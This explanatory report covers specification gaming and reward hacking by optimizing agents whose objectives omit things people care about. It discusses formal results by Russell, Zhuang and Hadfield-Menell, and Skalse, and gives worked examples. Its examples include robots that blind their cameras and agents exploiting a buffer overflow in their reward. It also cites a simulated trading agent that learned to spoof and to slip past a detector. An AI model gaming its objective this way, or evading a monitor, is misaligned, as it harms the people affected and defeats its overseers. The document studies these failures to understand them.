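# Specification gaming by expected utility maximizers with incomplete utility functions

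## Expected utility, utility functions and what operators leave out

An expected utility maximizer is an idealized decision-maker that assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system. But someone has to supply the utilities, and people tend to leave things out when they write down what they want. The maximizer gives no weight to whatever they left out, so it may score well on its stated objective in a way that the people who set the objective did not intend, which is usually called specification gaming.

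### The rule

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values together determine what it chooses, though some philosophers dispute this. Expected utility theory represents the beliefs as probabilities and the desires as utilities.

An action is something the agent can do. An outcome is a way things can end up, described finely enough to cover whatever the agent has preferences about. The probability P(o | a) is how likely outcome o is if the agent takes action a. The utility U(o) is a number that is higher the better the outcome. The expected utility of an action is then

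EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes o. The rule is to choose the action a for which this sum is largest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has a utility of 10.

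| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order (free hands best, wet worst), but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Anyone who writes a utility function for a machine therefore has to get the sizes of the gaps between outcomes roughly right, as well as their order.

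The rule owes much of its standing to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. If an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the rule's rivals, calls it "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", or of how to choose means to one's ends. Critics reply that the conditions are too strict, and that an agent can be described as a maximizer without having a utility function inside it.

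The theorem does not restrict what the utility function is about. Utility need not be money or pleasure, and it need not be selfish. A person who would rather give to charity than pay for lavish dinners can still follow the rule. Whether a maximizer is greedy or callous depends on what its utility function contains. A maximizer whose function gave enough weight to the neighbours' sleep would keep quiet at night.

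### Two utility functions

Suppose the walker shares a flat with someone who also has to go out, and the flat has only one umbrella. If the walker takes the umbrella and it rains, the flatmate gets soaked, which we count as a loss of 5 on the same scale. Taking the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × (5 − 5) + 0.4 × 5 = 2 and leaving it is still worth 4, so the right choice is to leave it. An agent working from the original table will still take it. Its arithmetic is correct, but no number in the table depends on the flatmate, so the agent makes the same choice even if it knows the flatmate will get wet.

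The original table is a proxy utility, the utility or reward function the agent works with. The corrected table stands in for the true utility, a function that would capture everything the operators care about. Operators are the people who build, deploy or instruct an AI system and whose concerns it is meant to serve. The flatmate's soaking is an omitted concern, something that counts in the true utility but is absent from the proxy. A concern is omitted if two outcomes that differ only in that respect get the same number from the proxy utility but different numbers from the true utility.

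Leaving a concern out of a utility function gives it a weight of zero, which is an extreme case of a more common error, getting a weight wrong. Even weights that are only somewhat off can reverse a decision, as the change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8 showed.

Experimenters can build this split into a test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small simulated environments, each with two scoring functions. The agent observes and learns from a reward function, while a performance function, hidden from the agent, measures how well it did what the designers wanted. The paper calls a task a specification problem when the two functions differ, because the mismatch imitates an incomplete reward function. The designers could write the performance functions because they had made up the tasks and knew what they wanted in each. They warned that a performance function written for one environment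 does not necessarily generalize to other instances of the same problem.

Outside a test of that sort, the true utility is usually a convenient fiction. Nobody has written it down, and a single function may not be able to capture everything people value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an ascetic monk and a happy libertine. There may be no good answer to which life contains more good, yet assigning utilities forces a comparison. Even without a complete true utility, there is reason to worry about omissions if the operators, shown two outcomes with the same proxy utility, would say that one is clearly worse.

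### Why operators leave things out

Some omissions are plain oversights. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a teacher who writes a reward function for a machine may forget to include some possible failures. The post adds that teachers should be unlikely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves. If that is right, the gaps should lie mostly among things that people seldom or never do, where the teacher has the least practice.

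Careful thought does not fully solve this problem, because there is so much to list. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward is only for moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to find and penalize every such disruption. They suggest that the designer should have specified something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". People rarely spell out such constraints when instructing each other, because the listener already knows them. A designer with the same habit will leave them out even though the machine lacks them.

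In other cases the operators know what they care about but can't measure it, or measuring it would take too long. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot whose goal is a clean office. The robot's cameras give an imperfect view of part of the office, so the designer may end up rewarding it according to how few messes it sees. Limited time has a similar effect. Ideally, the reward would depend on how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. No one can spend those hours on every training example, so the designer uses a quick check instead, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The designer therefore knowingly leaves out of the objective whatever the long inspection would have caught and the quick check misses.

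Amodei and colleagues think it more fruitful to treat wrong objectives as the product of general causes, such as imperfect measurement, than as careless design to be fixed one objective at a time. The reasons above mostly support them. An oversight is the fault of a particular designer, but a long inspection takes a lot of time and effort however conscientious the designer is, and no one has a complete list of common-sense constraints to copy. These examples don't settle how much of the gap better methods could close.

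### From Midas to Taylor

The worry is much older than computers. In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, applied the idea to machines. He wrote that anyone who uses a machine without being able to step in and correct it needs to be certain that the purpose built into it is the one they really want. Being able to step in matters because a wrong purpose does far less damage in a machine that its owners can stop in time.

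In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine meeting the letter of its goal in a way that violates what its programmers had in mind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives an example in *New paper*, a post announcing a paper by its research fellow Jessica Taylor. An AI system tasked with curing cancer lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of another terminal illness, so that people die before they can get cancer. The goal "reduce cancer rates" left out the requirement that patients go on living, presumably because nobody would think to add it.

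Taylor's paper "Quantilizers" appeared in 2015, and she presented it at an AAAI-16 workshop the following year. It puts an old worry in terms of decision theory. Taylor writes that a maximizer may arrive at solutions nobody intended if its utility function "does not quantify everything the operators care about". Her example is a maximizer that is given the task of winning money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. She adds that such solutions could become quite dangerous once AI systems are sufficiently intelligent and powerful. The paper proposes a different kind of agent, the quantilizer, which picks at random from among the better actions instead of always choosing the best one.

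These claims need different kinds of support. The arithmetic in the umbrella example is enough to show that an omission can change which action has the highest expected utility. The claim that the results could become dangerous as systems grow more powerful is a prediction about the world, so arithmetic alone can't establish it. The maximizer is a common model of an idealized agent, and how closely any real AI system resembles one is an open question.

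*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June 2016 and applied the idea to ordinary machine learning. Amodei and colleagues, most of them then at Google Brain and OpenAI, knew of the scenarios about superintelligent agents with misspecified objectives, but thought the problem could be discussed productively without them. Their version covers any agent working in a large and varied environment. They wrote that an objective covering only one aspect of that environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and that an agent optimizing it might cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. A designer who leaves a vase out of the objective probably wants it to stay where it is, but the objective gives a standing vase and a broken one the same value.

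### Gaming, hacking and side effects

Writers use several overlapping names for what goes wrong. A household robot whose job is to clean crumbs off the kitchen floor can illustrate them.

Suppose the robot sweeps up every crumb but breaks a vase because its shortest path ran through it. The robot has done what the owner asked, and the broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change to something the objective does not mention, caused while pursuing the objective. Side effects can also be good, as when the robot's brush happens to polish the tiles.

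Suppose instead that the robot pushes the crumbs into the hallway. The kitchen floor now has no crumbs, so the robot has fully met its stated objective, but the house is as dirty as before and the owner has gained nothing. This is a clear case of specification gaming. The term also covers breaking the vase, if that raised the robot's score.

Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at a reward signal. People mostly use the term for systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. If the robot's reward depends on how few crumbs its camera detects, it can learn to point the camera at the ceiling. Amodei and colleagues describe an office robot that closes its eyes to the same effect, and note that a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up might make messes on purpose. They also use "reward hacking" more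 broadly, for any clever and easy solution that formally maximizes the written objective but perverts its spirit. That would include the crumbs in the hallway.

An omitted concern can lie behind any of these. The owner's objective left out the vase, the rest of the house, or the requirement that the camera look at the floor. But reward hacking can also result from a fault in the implementation, even if the designer left out nothing that matters. Amodei and colleagues describe an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, a programming error that lets data spill into memory where it does not belong, and uses it to obtain an extremely high reward.

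## What a maximizer does to the things its utility function omits

Suppose a farm gives an expected utility maximizer control of its irrigation pumps. The agent's utility function counts the size of the harvest. The farmers also care about the fish in the river, but the function omits the fish, which gives them a weight of zero. If two pumping plans give the same harvest, the agent may therefore pick the one that kills the fish.

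Most plans don't tie, though. If pumping another thousand litres adds one sack of grain, the plan with the extra pumping scores higher, whatever happens in the river. A farmer who cared even slightly about the fish would at some point give up the extra grain to protect them. The agent never would, because its utility function gives harm to the fish zero weight, however large the harm.

The damage can grow large because the crop and the fish need the same water. Once the agent has taken one thousand litres, it has the same reason to take the next thousand. It stops when the river is empty or when more water would not help the crop. If the fields become waterlogged first, some fish survive, but only because the fields cannot drain any more water.

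### Russell's version

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the general point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, with an objective that depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. On the farm, the river level is such a variable, and its extreme value is zero. Russell thought the danger comes from a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, by AI Impacts, says that by quality he meant the expected utility of the actions.

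Russell wrote "often", and two forum posts question how often. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the claim is not obviously true if the variables only have to reach some plausible value. More control over the world will help a machine that makes as many widgets as it can, and also one with a target of 10,000. Even a machine with a target of 15 can do harm if it is a maximizer, though it might seem likely to make its 15 widgets and leave everything else alone. If its utility is 1 for making exactly 15 widgets and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is the probability of making exactly 15, so it will accept any damage to omitted concerns that raises this probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. As the post's title suggests, reducing the variation around a modest target is also a kind of optimization.

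The other post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It objects that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. The objection has some merit, because uncertainty makes a maximizer careful, but only about its own proxy utility. A pump controller that was unsure about next year's rain might well leave water in the river to save it for the crop, and the fish would benefit only as far as their needs coincide with the crop's.

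### A robot that knows some of what matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of Russell's claim in a model with a human and a robot. The human's true utility U(s) for a state s depends on L attributes of the world and rises with each of them. The human can change the world only through the robot, and can tell the robot about only J < L of the attributes. The robot's proxy utility depends on those J attributes and rises with each of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the attributes that the proxy omits "unmentioned attributes".

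Each attribute k has a lower bound bₖ. The world can't supply unlimited amounts of everything at once, so the model includes a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Having more of anything therefore uses up some of whatever is scarce. The robot starts from some initial state and changes the world gradually without breaking the constraint. Its proxy utility eventually gets as high as the constraint allows, or keeps growing if there is no limit. The model doesn't specify how the robot searches, so the results hold for any method that eventually achieves this.

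Theorem 1 covers the case where the world settles into a final state. In that state, every attribute the utility function omits is at its lower bound, bₖ.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound in the final state. Lowering it slightly would free some of the scarce resource, because C rises with every attribute, and the robot could use that resource to raise an attribute that the proxy mentions. The new state would satisfy the constraint and have a higher proxy utility, since the proxy doesn't depend on the lowered attribute. So the robot had not yet reached the best state for its proxy, which contradicts the assumption that it had finished.

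This argument holds however much the human cares about the attribute that the robot lowers, and however bad the rate of exchange is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a worst case in which an attribute in the proxy utility function rises at a rate of ε while an omitted one falls at a rate of 1/ε. If ε is 0.001, the robot gives up a million units of the omitted attribute for each unit of the included one, and its proxy utility still goes up.

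This result strengthens Russell's "often" to "always", but only under some strong assumptions. Every attribute must draw on the shared resource, more of any attribute in the proxy must always raise the proxy's value, and the robot must optimize the proxy fully. The waterlogged fields would violate the second assumption, because past some point more water stops helping.

The theorem also doesn't show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose the human cares about two attributes, a unit of either uses one unit of the resource, and the human values a unit of the first ten times as much as a unit of the second. The human would then put the whole resource into the first attribute, so maximizing a proxy that omits the second leads to the same state the human would choose.

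### A recommender with four attributes

To see when the outcome is bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a content recommendation system, which decides what posts or videos to show people. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention and the interface's limited space, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

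The table illustrates this with numbers chosen for this report. Every attribute has a lower bound of 0. The system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so the squares add up to the full allowance (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100). Lower rows show later states of the system as the robot optimizes the proxy.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
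|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Until the halfway point, the robot does what its designers hoped, and true utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest value the constraint allows. After that, true utility falls while proxy utility keeps rising in every row. The last step is the worst trade, because it uses up the last two units of diversity and well-being to add only about 0.14 to the proxy.

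True utility rises and then falls because the attributes are squared, so the more there is of an attribute, the more of the allowance another unit takes up. At the start, giving up a small amount of diversity frees enough room for seven times as much revenue. When all four attributes stand at 5, it frees enough for an equal amount, and by the fifth row, only a seventh as much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility that an attribute adds per unit of the resource its sensitivity. True utility rises as long as the robot moves resources from attributes with low sensitivity to those with high sensitivity, but a robot maximizing the proxy has no reason to stop when the order reverses.

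In the paper's version of the example, true utility also rises at first, then falls quickly and ends below where it started, whichever two attributes the designers include. With the illustrative numbers, including any two attributes gives a final true utility of 14.1. Including three would give 17.3, which is below the best possible 20 but above the starting value, so leaving something out isn't always worse than having no robot.

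The loss in this illustration is limited, because a feed with no diversity and no well-being still gets full credit for its revenue and engagement. Suppose instead that true utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four attributes, which suits attributes that people can't do without. Halving any one of them then lowers utility by the same amount, however little of it is left. Utility begins at 3.9, peaks at 6.4 when all four attributes are at 5, and is back at 3.9 in the fifth row. It then drops to about −0.7 when diversity and well-being are at 0.1 each, and to about −5.3 when they are at 0.01. Including three of the four attributes in the utility function no longer helps, because true utility falls without limit as the fourth approaches zero.

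### When the loss has no floor

Theorem 2 explains what the two versions of the recommender have in common and where they differ. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem u-costly if optimizing the proxy necessarily brings true utility down to u or below, where u can be any level. If the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have a true utility of at least u is compact for every u, then any proxy that omits an attribute makes the problem u-costly for any u, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can optimize without necessarily bringing true utility down to u or below.

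"Compact" is a mathematical term for a set that contains its edges and doesn't stretch off to infinity. Here it means, loosely, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The condition fails if attributes can be traded for one another indefinitely at a rate that keeps true utility constant. Suppose true utility is the sum of two attributes and that sum can be at most 10. A state with 1,000 of the first and −990 of the second is possible and has a utility of 10, as does a state with 1,000,000 of the first and −999,990 of the second. A robot could therefore lower the second attribute without limit and leave the human no worse off.

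The argument that compactness leads to loss is similar to the proof of Theorem 1. The set of states worth at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy utility in the set. From that state, if the lower bound leaves room, the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute a little and raise a mentioned one. This increases the proxy utility, so the new state must be outside the set. A robot that maximizes its proxy utility must therefore end up in a state worth less than u.

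The recommender with logarithms meets both conditions if we measure each attribute by its logarithm, which has no lower bound. The recommender with the plain sum can't cause unlimited loss because its attributes can't fall below zero. In practice, the harm depends largely on how bad things are when an omitted concern reaches its minimum. A feed with no diversity may only be dull, but if the omitted concern were breathable air, true utility would collapse long before the air ran out.

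Given some technical assumptions, the set is compact if every attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that the utility gained per extra unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute increases. Many things people value seem to behave like this, at least roughly. The other assumptions have to be checked for each environment.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by the Fudan NLP Group (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), offers a similar explanation for reward hacking in today's language models, which it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Developers care about many features of an answer, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety, and training compresses these into a simple score. Different answers then get the same score. For example, a flawed evaluator may rate a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. The survey adds that a high score is easier to get in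 the evaluator's blind spots. In the terms of the earlier model, the scarce resource is computation rather than water or screen space, and training sacrifices the proof's validity to save it.

### How rare a safe proxy is

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked where a robot ends up if it optimizes a proxy as far as it can. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether improving a proxy could make things worse at any point along the way. They work with policies, which are rules that set an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The value J(π) is the total reward the agent can expect from following policy π, with later rewards usually counting for less.

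Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward J₁ is hackable with respect to the true reward J₂ if the set of policies under consideration contains a pair, π and π′, where switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the two functions are unhackable, so improving the proxy may leave the true reward unchanged but can never reduce it.

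Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. They conclude that, roughly, it is fine for a proxy to leave out details if all of them together matter less than any single detail it includes.

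The proxy that omits only the kitchen is the safer of the two, but it also becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability instead of always or never. Suppose one policy is to clean only the attic, which scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another is to always clean the kitchen and to clean the attic with probability 0.9, which scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, but the owner would much prefer the second.

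Two reward functions are hackable if one ranks a policy above another and the other ranks it below. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose from all policies, including those that involve chance, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant. The reasoning is easiest to follow for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to whichever policy the coin selects. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant, they must share a best policy and a worst policy. Both functions can then be rescaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 100. Suppose some policy scored 40 on the proxy and 60 on the true reward. A fair coin toss between the best and worst policies would score 50 on both, so the proxy would rank the coin toss above that policy and the true reward would rank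 it below, which would make the pair hackable. Every policy must therefore get the same score on both scales.

If the agent can bring about two outcomes that differ only in an omitted concern, the proxy and the true reward don't rank all policies in the same order. The proxy is then hackable unless it is constant, in which case it gives the agent no guidance. This holds even among policies that already come close to the proxy's maximum. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps, because there is then always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward, though the designers would still have to find it.

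Still, hackability is a weak property. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, even over policies that no optimizer would find. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the plates dirty would score badly on its proxy and very well on the true reward. That possibility makes the proxy hackable, although it is no cause for concern.

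*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as current practice. Such a proxy is hackable if the best policy according to the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. If we ignore the correlation requirement and use the starting point of the first recommender illustration as the reference, the proxy with two attributes is hackable, because true reward falls from 16 to 14.1. The proxy with three attributes is not, because true reward rises to 17.3. Both are hackable under the stricter definition. Someone deciding whether to switch a system on will usually care more about the comparison with current practice.

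### Omissions that do no harm

Most of what a utility function omits comes to no harm. The pump controller's function also omits the orbit of Jupiter, which the controller can't affect. If an agent's actions can't change a concern, and that concern is added to the rest of the true utility, omitting it changes every action's expected utility by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The second condition matters because a concern the agent can't change may still affect the value of its options. In the earlier umbrella example, the walker can't affect the rain, but a utility table that ignored it would lead to bad choices, because the rain changes how much the umbrella is worth.

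An omitted concern that the agent could affect may still be safe if it doesn't compete with the proxy for resources. Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic but has enough charge and time for the whole house. It can clean the kitchen without losing any reward, but it has no incentive to do so, so the owner can't count on a clean kitchen. Concerns that don't compete with the proxy may also be less common than they seem, because so many activities use the same time, money and energy.

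Other things that the utility function omits increase along with the proxy. Suppose the fish eat insects that would otherwise damage the crop. The controller will then keep as many fish in the river as is best for the harvest, which may be fewer than the farmers want. If it can buy a pesticide that controls the insects with less water, it no longer has a reason to keep the fish, even if good harvests and healthy rivers have gone together for a century. The link between harvests and fish is enough to protect them only if it holds for everything the controller might do, including things that no farmer has tried.

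Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the guaranteed loss disappears if the robot holds every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level, or if the human keeps updating the proxy as the world changes.

### Contracts between people

People also leave things out when they instruct each other, and the results are usually tolerable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. Economists and lawyers have long known that a contract can almost never cover every circumstance, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

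Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the box-moving robot of Amodei and colleagues and the vase in its path. Suppose a person takes the same job under a contract that pays for each box and doesn't mention vases. When a vase appears, the person walks around it. The law and the customs of the workplace supply a term the parties never wrote down. Someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or damage their reputation, and will probably feel guilty. The employer can rely on this when drafting the contract and doesn't need to think of vases in advance.

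Legal penalties and guilt protect a vase from a maximizer only if they change the agent's expected utility. Even if the agent knows the law of damages thoroughly, a fine affects its choices only if paying it lowers the agent's proxy utility, and guilt does so only if someone has put an equivalent into the function. A person's contract is as incomplete as a robot's reward function, but the person had many other concerns before signing it.

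Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Russell has argued that AI's standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimize, will become increasingly untenable in real applications because objectives are difficult to specify completely and correctly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward function, as contracts do. They don't think designers could simply write those norms in, because the norms depend so much on the setting. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that a trauma patient needs at once, nobody minds if the vase breaks, unless it is a sacred object and the patient believes that breaking it would anger the gods.

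Law and custom don't always protect what a contract leaves out, even between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary with no incentive can work better. Similarly, weakening a self-driving car's reward for speed might give more influence to its reward for courteous driving, which is harder to specify correctly.

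Weakening the incentive works on teachers because they also care about things other than the bonus, and a smaller bonus gives those things more influence. It works on the car if the reward function also includes a term for courtesy, but it does nothing if the function depends only on speed. Dividing every utility by ten leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the agent drives as before.

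## The trading agent that is indifferent to a market crash

Taylor's stock-market agent is much like the pump controller. Its proxy utility counts its own profit but omits the losses that a crash would cause everyone else. Unlike the pump controller, which gains nothing from dead fish, a trader can make money from a crash by betting beforehand that prices will fall.

### Three strategies

The table below uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars. A crash would cost other people $10,000 million. The agent can choose from three strategies. Strategy A is safe trading that earns $1 million. Strategy B is heavy trading that earns $3 million but has a 1% chance of setting off a crash. Strategy C is to bet on a fall in prices and then try to cause one, which has a 50% chance of working. The agent earns $40 million if it works and loses $5 million if it doesn't.

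| Strategy | Chance of a crash | Proxy utility (expected profit) | Expected loss to others | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trade safely | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: trade heavily | 1% | 3 | 100 | −97 |
| C: bet on a crash and try to cause it | 50% | 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 | 5,000 | −4,982.5 |

True utility here is the agent's profit minus other people's losses, counting every dollar equally. It ranks A first, B second and C last, and the proxy ranks them in reverse. As in the umbrella example, the agent makes the same choice even if it knows how much others would lose. A trader too small or too unskilled to move the market could not choose C.

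B and C both risk a crash. An agent following B earns its $3 million whether or not the market crashes, so a crash would be an accident, and the agent would lose nothing if someone removed the risk. An agent following C earns its $40 million only if prices collapse, so it has a reason to make a crash more likely and to get around anyone who tries to prevent one.

Forbidding C would cut the expected loss to others from $5,000 million to $100 million. But B would then have the highest proxy utility, 3 against 1, so the agent would still impose an expected loss of $100 million on others to earn an extra $2 million.

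Giving other people's losses a small weight can have the same result. Suppose the operators subtract one cent from the agent's utility for every dollar that others lose. C then scores 17.5 − 50 = −32.5, B scores 3 − 1 = 2 and A still scores 1, so the agent picks B. With any weight between about 0.3 and 2 cents per dollar, the agent doesn't crash the market deliberately but still risks crashing it by accident.

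B is also harder for a supervisor to notice than C, because C involves a large bet on falling prices while B looks like ordinary trading. B would beat A even on true utility if the chance of a crash were below 1 in 5,000, so someone has to estimate that chance to judge whether B is acceptable. The agent has no reason to estimate it, because no answer would change its choice. A quantilizing trader could have the same problem. It would rarely pick C if human traders rarely do, but it might pick B if humans often trade that way.

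### A selling program that ignored price

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down more than 4% on the day fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that September, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. According to the account, a large investor set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall.

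The program had to keep its sales at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This can be a sensible way to sell on a calm day, when heavy volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The program therefore sold faster, even though prices were falling, and finished in about 20 minutes. On another day in the preceding 12 months, the same investor had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a large order, using methods that accounted for price and time.

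On this account, the program behaved roughly like an agent following strategy B. It caused damage that its instructions gave it no reason to avoid, and it didn't profit from the damage. But it wasn't a maximizer, because it followed one fixed rule without comparing alternatives or predicting anything. The flash crash is therefore evidence about the effects of omissions in an agent's instructions, but it provides little evidence about what strong optimization would add.

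The program's contribution to the crash is also disputed. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the program sold the contracts, replied that the sales made up less than 9% of the volume during that period and that more than half of them took place while prices were rising. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same futures market and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. If CME is right, leaving price out of the instruction mattered much less than the official account suggests.

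### Agents that learned to manipulate

Sarao's offence was spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can fill them. A spoofer might buy some shares and then place many orders to buy more at slightly below the current price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and bid the price up. The spoofer then sells its shares at the higher price and cancels the buy orders.

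Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, asked whether a trading agent could learn this tactic without anyone intending it to. He simulated a market with 1,000 fairly simple traders and ten high-frequency traders that predict prices from the list of outstanding orders. He then added an agent that learned by trial and error. Its reward was the money it gained or lost each time it sold its shares, minus a small fee for every request it sent to the exchange. It could buy at once, offer to buy at a slightly lower price, sell, cancel its offers, replace them, or do nothing. Each action is legal by itself, and only certain sequences amount to spoofing.

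Byrd also trained a detector on about 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, some from a spoofing program he had written by hand. The detector gives each sequence a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means the sequence looks like spoofing. He then compared several agents.

| Trading agent | Average daily profit | Detector score | Average result for high-frequency traders |
|---|---|---|---|
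| Hand-written honest rule | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learning agent that can't cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Hand-written spoofing rule | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learning agent with all actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learning agent steered by the detector | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The learning agent with all actions discovered spoofing, although its reward measured only money. It earned even more, $120,997 a day, when Byrd set the size of its offers at 1,500 shares instead of the 2,500 in the table. At both sizes, the high-frequency traders' losses, an omitted concern, were several times larger than the agent's profit.

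To steer the agent in the last row, Byrd lowered the probability of any action that would make its recent history look more like spoofing. The agent's detector score fell to almost zero, and it kept about a third of the profit. But it still earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule, and the high-frequency traders still lost about 50 times as much as they did alongside the honest rule. The agent may have found a legitimate strategy that the honest rule doesn't use, or a kind of manipulation that the detector can't detect, which Byrd acknowledges the guidance can't inhibit. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for governing AI in finance, describes another simulation in which a model learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as market making, the legitimate business of quoting prices to both buyers and sellers.

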